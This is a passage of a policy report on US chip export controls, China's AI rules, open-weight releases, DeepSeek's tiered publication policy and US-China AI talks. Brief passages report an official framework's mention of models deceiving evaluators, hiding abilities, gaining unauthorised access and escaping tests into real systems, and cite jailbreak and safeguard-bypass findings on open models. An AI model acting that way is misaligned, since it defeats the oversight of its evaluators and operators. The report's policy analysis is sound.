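**Hypothetical example.** A Chinese developer rents 757 H100s from one data centre, which has no other Chinese customers, and keeps them at 40 per cent of their peak speed:

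757 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At that rate, the developer would need about four months to match the compute used to pre-train Kimi K2, more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. It could rent from several data centres, but they might count as linked if it connected them to train one model.

Serving a model to customers is easier to divide than training one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running K3, so 757 chips would make 11 separate systems, each able to answer requests independently. A developer could spread them across unconnected operators, so the rule will probably restrict large training runs more than sales of a finished model.

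### What remains open under the rule

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. The National Law Review points out that chips installed there have not been exported, so a Chinese company could rent a large cluster in Texas without triggering the rule, although other restrictions might apply.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined or to each one separately, which matters to an operator with ten small Chinese customers. The rule refers to "companies" in the plural, which suggests a combined total, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as computing supplied to a single company.

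BIS's earlier advice on rented computing leaves its legal authority open to challenge. It had also supported the still-pending Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS has a stronger argument here than it had for cutting off Fable 5, because the chips have crossed a border and export law already lets it control how buyers use exported goods. That argument is weaker when a data centre accepts a new customer without moving any hardware.

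BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, though Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. Applying for a licence is therefore risky for existing operators, because the application could reveal conduct that BIS considers a past violation. But operators that continue without a licence after the 90 days end on 17 February 2027 may face export restrictions.

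The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split between agencies. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could change the text. It must also deal with the rule's effects on allies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities, and predicts immediate disruption for some chip designers in Israel.

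### Chip bills in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. The original version would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could then block a licence by joint resolution. But a president can veto a joint resolution, so opponents would often need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a sale the administration wanted.

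The revised version is much stricter. Lau and colleagues report that it would end sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as Chinese companies' remote use of such chips, with no expiry date. It would also prevent a later administration from reopening those sales without a new law.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location and exporters to report signs of diversion. It would help enforce existing controls without changing which chips China may buy.

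Supporters want to add language from these and other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes. The House approved its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version has no comparable chip restrictions. A proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries have both supported adding restrictions to the final bill. Lawmakers were still circulating revised wording at the start of December, and none of these provisions appears to have become law.

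### Evidence of the effect on Chinese developers

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to its next generation of models. Developers may exaggerate a shortage to explain a weaker product or attract state support, but Lin's complaint is specific enough to take seriously.

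The same companies have kept releasing strong models. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 controls. The 2023 rule restricted the H800, but DeepSeek could keep those it had. Moonshot later released K3, and open-weight models now trail the leading hosted ones by only a few months.

These releases show that the controls have not kept Chinese developers from building capable models. The controls may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what the developers would have built with more chips. The past two years were also a poor test of the controls, because Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad and BIS left it unclear whether the chips could be sold to their foreign subsidiaries. Some of K3's training may have used restricted chips, as American critics of Moonshot allege.

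Better training methods can partly make up for a shortage of compute. Moonshot claims that K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as those used for K2 a year earlier. If so, a control that cut the company's training compute by 60 per cent would cancel about a year of such progress. Moonshot could still improve, but American developers can also adopt efficient methods and use them on more chips.

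When a developer lacks the chips to serve all its customers, publishing a model's weights lets other companies serve them. Other companies offered K3 as soon as its weights came out, so users did not have to wait for Moonshot to find more chips. K3's licence also means Moonshot can earn money when the largest hosts run the model on their own hardware. A chip shortage may therefore limit a Chinese developer's own service and its next training run but do little to slow the spread of its current model. It may also give the developer another reason to publish its weights.

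### How the controls fail

A developer can get around a chip shortage in at least four ways, which leave different traces.

| Route | What could reveal it | What might still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Inspections, serial numbers, sales records and location checks | Chips that someone moves after an inspection |
| Overseas rental | Customer and ownership checks, payment records | Shell companies and small rentals from unconnected operators |
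| Chinese-designed chips | Foundry orders and examination of finished products | Production inside China |
| Distillation | Patterns in a hosted developer's logs | Requests spread across many ordinary-looking accounts |

Smuggling chips breaches the controls, but using chips designed and made in China may not. The United States can detect such chips without being able to stop their production. It has more influence when a Chinese designer uses a foreign factory that depends on American technology. The November rule gives these factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls, and treats designers from some countries more strictly.

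A data centre can start renting out access to its chips long after a lawful sale. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an installed chip may need a new authorisation if the data centre changes how it uses the chip. The seller's checks at purchase will miss such a change, so BIS will need later inspections or reports from people inside the data centre.

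Distillation involves no chip transaction, so only the developer of the copied model is likely to notice it. A developer that uses distillation still needs some computing power, because it has to train its own model on the copied model's answers.

### Checks built into chips

Nvidia announced in November that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. One method gives each chip a secret key, which it uses to sign a reply to a server in a known place. The server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within about 1,000 kilometres:

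200 km × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A server in Singapore could use a fast reply from a chip to rule out that the chip is in China, whose nearest province is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is harder to interpret because network congestion also causes delays. If a chip stops replying, it may be broken, offline or in China, and someone has to check in person.

Checking a chip's location could expose smuggling but would not detect remote rental, because a developer in Beijing could use a chip in Malaysia while it correctly reported its location.

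Chips could also occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are training, as Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Inspectors could compare these fingerprints with the developer's account of the training run. A regulator could then check whether the run crossed a compute threshold without relying on outside estimates like those for K3. But the developer would have to give inspectors its training records, which would remove the main advantage of chip controls over other rules.

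A stronger proposal is to build chips that slow down or stop unless their owners regularly renew a digital licence. A government could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, or in principle demand safety tests before a developer published its next model. Buyers would have good reason to distrust these chips, since a hostile government or a hacker with the keys could shut down a data centre. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote shut-off functions in a chip made for the Chinese market. Requiring these functions could push Chinese developers towards domestic chips sooner.

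None of these checks would work well on models whose weights are already public. People could run those models on older or Chinese chips that lack the checks. A chip programmed to block a listed model would also have to identify it, and changing a few of the model's weights would give it a different fingerprint.

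## Regulating open-weight developers at home: China's rules

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have their staff and offices in China, so Chinese authorities can question, inspect and punish them far more easily than EU or US authorities can. But China's binding rules on generative AI mainly apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. No Chinese rule known to be in force requires a developer to get approval before publishing a model's weights. DeepSeek has set its own conditions, and the government is considering limits on exports.

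### What a public service must do

China's main rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers most general chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, says some of these steps may come before launch.

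The assessment is largely about content. A service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce material the state bans, such as calls to overthrow the government. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* (Jackson, 2025) cites a report that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, tested models by asking about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. A model that is very good at hacking could pass such a test.

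The duties continue after launch. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model, for example by retraining it. The provider must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. This lets the CAC learn how a company trained its model, although the duty applies because the company provides a service.

Two further sets of rules apply to services. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with a hidden notice in the file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible one. Rules on human-like services, such as AI companions, have applied since 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, and would have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The duties in the final text may differ. Someone who runs a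 private copy of K3 can leave out both the labels and the reminders.

### Whether publishing weights counts as a service

Article 2 limits the Interim Measures to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Weights generate no content until someone runs them, so on a natural reading, posting them for download falls outside the Measures. The table applies this reading to K3.

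| Activity | Do the Interim Measures apply? |
|---|---|
| Moonshot offers K3 to the public in China through its app | Yes |
| Moonshot sells API access to Chinese companies that run public chatbots | Probably, because the definition of a provider includes those who supply the service through an API |
| Moonshot posts the weights for download | Probably not to the posting itself |
| A Chinese company runs downloaded weights in a public app | Yes, and that company is the provider |
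| A Chinese factory or university uses K3 only internally | No |
| A German company runs K3 for customers in Germany | No |

Moonshot still comes under the CAC's supervision because it runs a Chinese service on the same model. Any assessment before K3's launch would also have come at least eleven days before the weights were public. But an assessment of the service would not necessarily cover what people could do by modifying the weights. A developer that published a model without running a service in China could also avoid the assessment.

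Huawei and Zhejiang University made their own version of DeepSeek's R1 to meet the content rules, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. Jackson reports that this version blocked nearly all of 14 common types of harmful content and scored within 1 per cent of the original on several ability tests. But it withstood only a little over 40 per cent of jailbreak attempts. A company abroad could just as easily retrain published weights to ignore Chinese law.

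### What official texts say about open models and severe risks

Chinese officials know that open weights carry particular risks. In September 2025, a standards body linked to the CAC warned that openly released foundation models could pass their flaws on to products built on them, according to tech360.tv. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 came out the same month. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that version 3.0 replaced it on 14 September 2026.

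TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, prepared the new version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the CAC's guidance. The framework notes that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safeguards, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because their developers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them.

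The framework covers political content, but also models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or obtain access without permission. It mentions models that escaped from a test and broke into real systems, evidently a reference to incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face. It also warns that attackers can now run complex hacking operations by giving instructions in ordinary language.

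Zhao explains that the framework is only guidance, and that it asks developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right of access. Ignoring its advice on open models would not itself break the law. Officials could still use the framework as a basis for later standards or for informal pressure.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding but much less specific. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not mention open-source models or set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold one, so a company cannot tell from it whether it may publish a model. The article does give the government a basis for writing such a rule.

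### What developers and outside testers report

Of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, had published safety test results, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026). Companies may have tested more models, since no law requires them to publish the results. Many of the 857 were presumably small models or variants, so the share for flagship models could be higher.

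| Developer | What it has disclosed | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Exploit tests for K3; a reduced hacking score for K3.1 Pro | British and American government testers saw no full takeover by K3 in 41 tasks |
| DeepSeek | A release policy covering cyber, chemical and biological risks, among others | FAR.AI found weak safeguards in V4-Pro |
| Alibaba | Reduced hacking ability in a recent model | No comparable government test known |
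| Zhipu | Security reviews and warnings to organisations before it released GLM-5.3 | NIST rated its newest model the best open-weight model at hacking |

The disclosures are mostly about hacking. None of the four is known to have published detailed results on whether its latest model helps with biological weapons, which is a serious omission.

DeepSeek's record shows how uneven disclosure has been. In a 2025 paper, the company acknowledged that sharing its models openly creates a risk of misuse and advised companies using open models to add their own risk controls. But Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documents for V3.2, released that December. The newsletter said that the model was probably not dangerous, but that outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or kept the results private.

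The research organisation FAR.AI found in its *Security Stress Test* (2026) that the safeguards of the later V4-Pro were brittle. It warned that once someone shares a way to bypass them, others can use it indefinitely on the published weights.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that could lead it to keep its most capable models' weights private. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek compares each unreleased model with its competitors in every area and gives it one of three tiers. Inc. Russia describes them as follows:

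- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open models in the area. DeepSeek can publish the weights after its standard checks.
- **L2:** The model equals or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones. Publication requires a further risk assessment and approval from the company's ethics committee, and may happen in stages.
- **L3:** The model equals or beats the best closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek must establish a sufficient safety margin before it publishes the weights. Otherwise it may delay the release, offer a different version or limit some abilities.

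DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model through its own service. It will also switch off the service's protections when it tests models it may release for download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

The tiers depend on what competitors have released, so a model's tier can change even though the model does not.

In a hypothetical hacking test, the best open model solves 50 per cent of the tasks and the best closed model solves 80 per cent. A new DeepSeek model that solves 60 per cent would be in L2. If Moonshot then published a model that solved 70 per cent, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval.

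DeepSeek's release would add less risk by then, but the least cautious developer can lower the standard for everyone else in this way. A fixed limit, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, would not change. DeepSeek plans to check L3 models against red lines, but Actualno reports that the company bases them mainly on expert judgement.

The policy is a voluntary commitment that DeepSeek's own committee applies and DeepSeek can rewrite. No Chinese authority is known to have approved it or to have the power to punish a breach. DeepSeek has not yet withheld a model under the policy, so its commitment will not be tested until it has its first L3 model.

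European law may have influenced the policy. DeepSeek writes of "systemic" risks, the AI Act's term, and the policy's four areas closely match those in the EU's Code of Practice, which the company has not signed. A written policy would help a company that has to satisfy the European Commission without signing the Code. Domestic pressure may also have contributed, since the policy came less than three months after the new framework and while Beijing was considering rules on exports.

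### How firm the reports of Chinese limits are

The idea of limiting publication was public by May 2026, when Chinese legal experts discussed open-source AI at a roundtable. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) describes their proposal, which an official journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Under it, developers would register basic open-source tools and submit more advanced ones to a security review. They could not release the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or could release them only for use within China. The proposal had no legal force.

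By July, the Ministry of Commerce was leading meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks. Officials discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, and treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear when or whether the limits would take effect.

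The ministry's October draft on exports of hacking tools and "world-leading" language models is the firmest step so far. Because the draft is public, it is much better evidence than the July report, but it does not appear to have become law by December. A company should therefore not treat Chinese weights as banned, but it also should not assume that the next version of a model it uses will be available.

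Such a rule would also have to define an export. If Moonshot posted weights on a Chinese website, people abroad could download them unless the site checked its users, and even then one approved user could pass the files on. Limiting a model to domestic use would therefore require much stricter control than an ordinary download page provides. The rule could slow foreign competitors without making the model any safer inside China.

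Beijing also has reasons to let developers keep releasing weights. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that free models bring foreign governments and businesses to Chinese cloud services, chips and training programmes, and that adopters depend more on the next release than on the copy they have. An export limit would let Beijing use that dependence, but it would also give those customers a reason to leave. Developers have money at stake as well, since Moonshot's income from its own API has reportedly tripled since it released K3.

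State media have defended open models on safety grounds. Global Times' *What China's open-source AI reveals as a credible global shield* points out that Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack after leading American models refused to process the evidence. This is a good example of filters hindering a defender. It does not show that every new model is safe to publish, since an attacker could also use GLM-5.2 without filters.

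An account run by the state broadcaster CCTV took a more qualified view in an article that HK01 also published as *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*. It proposed leaving basic capabilities open, limiting access to some frontier ones, and requiring safety tests and access controls for high-risk ones. DeepSeek's policy and the roundtable's proposal have much in common with this. If Beijing regulates publication, a tiered rule looks more likely than a complete ban.

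### The dialogue with the United States

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May to start government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would work on a protocol to keep "these models" away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, the two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, with the next round of talks due in November (Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026)).

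No published agenda confirms that open-weight models are a topic. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) notes that American media listed misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors as one of three AI subjects for the May summit, but that neither government had officially confirmed it. Bessent's remark could refer to open weights, but he might equally have meant the theft of a closed model. The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*, a guide to the main disputes before the September summit, covers military risks, distillation, chips and regulation.

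It is also unclear whether the November round took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, Abiri (2026) proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

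Open weights would suit such talks in one respect. The Wire China argues that researchers in either country can inspect and test a published model without special access or trust in the other government. American and Chinese testers could run the same tests on K3 and compare the results, but only after publication. To stop a dangerous release, Beijing would have to act on results from tests run before publication, and Washington would have to trust Beijing's account of them.
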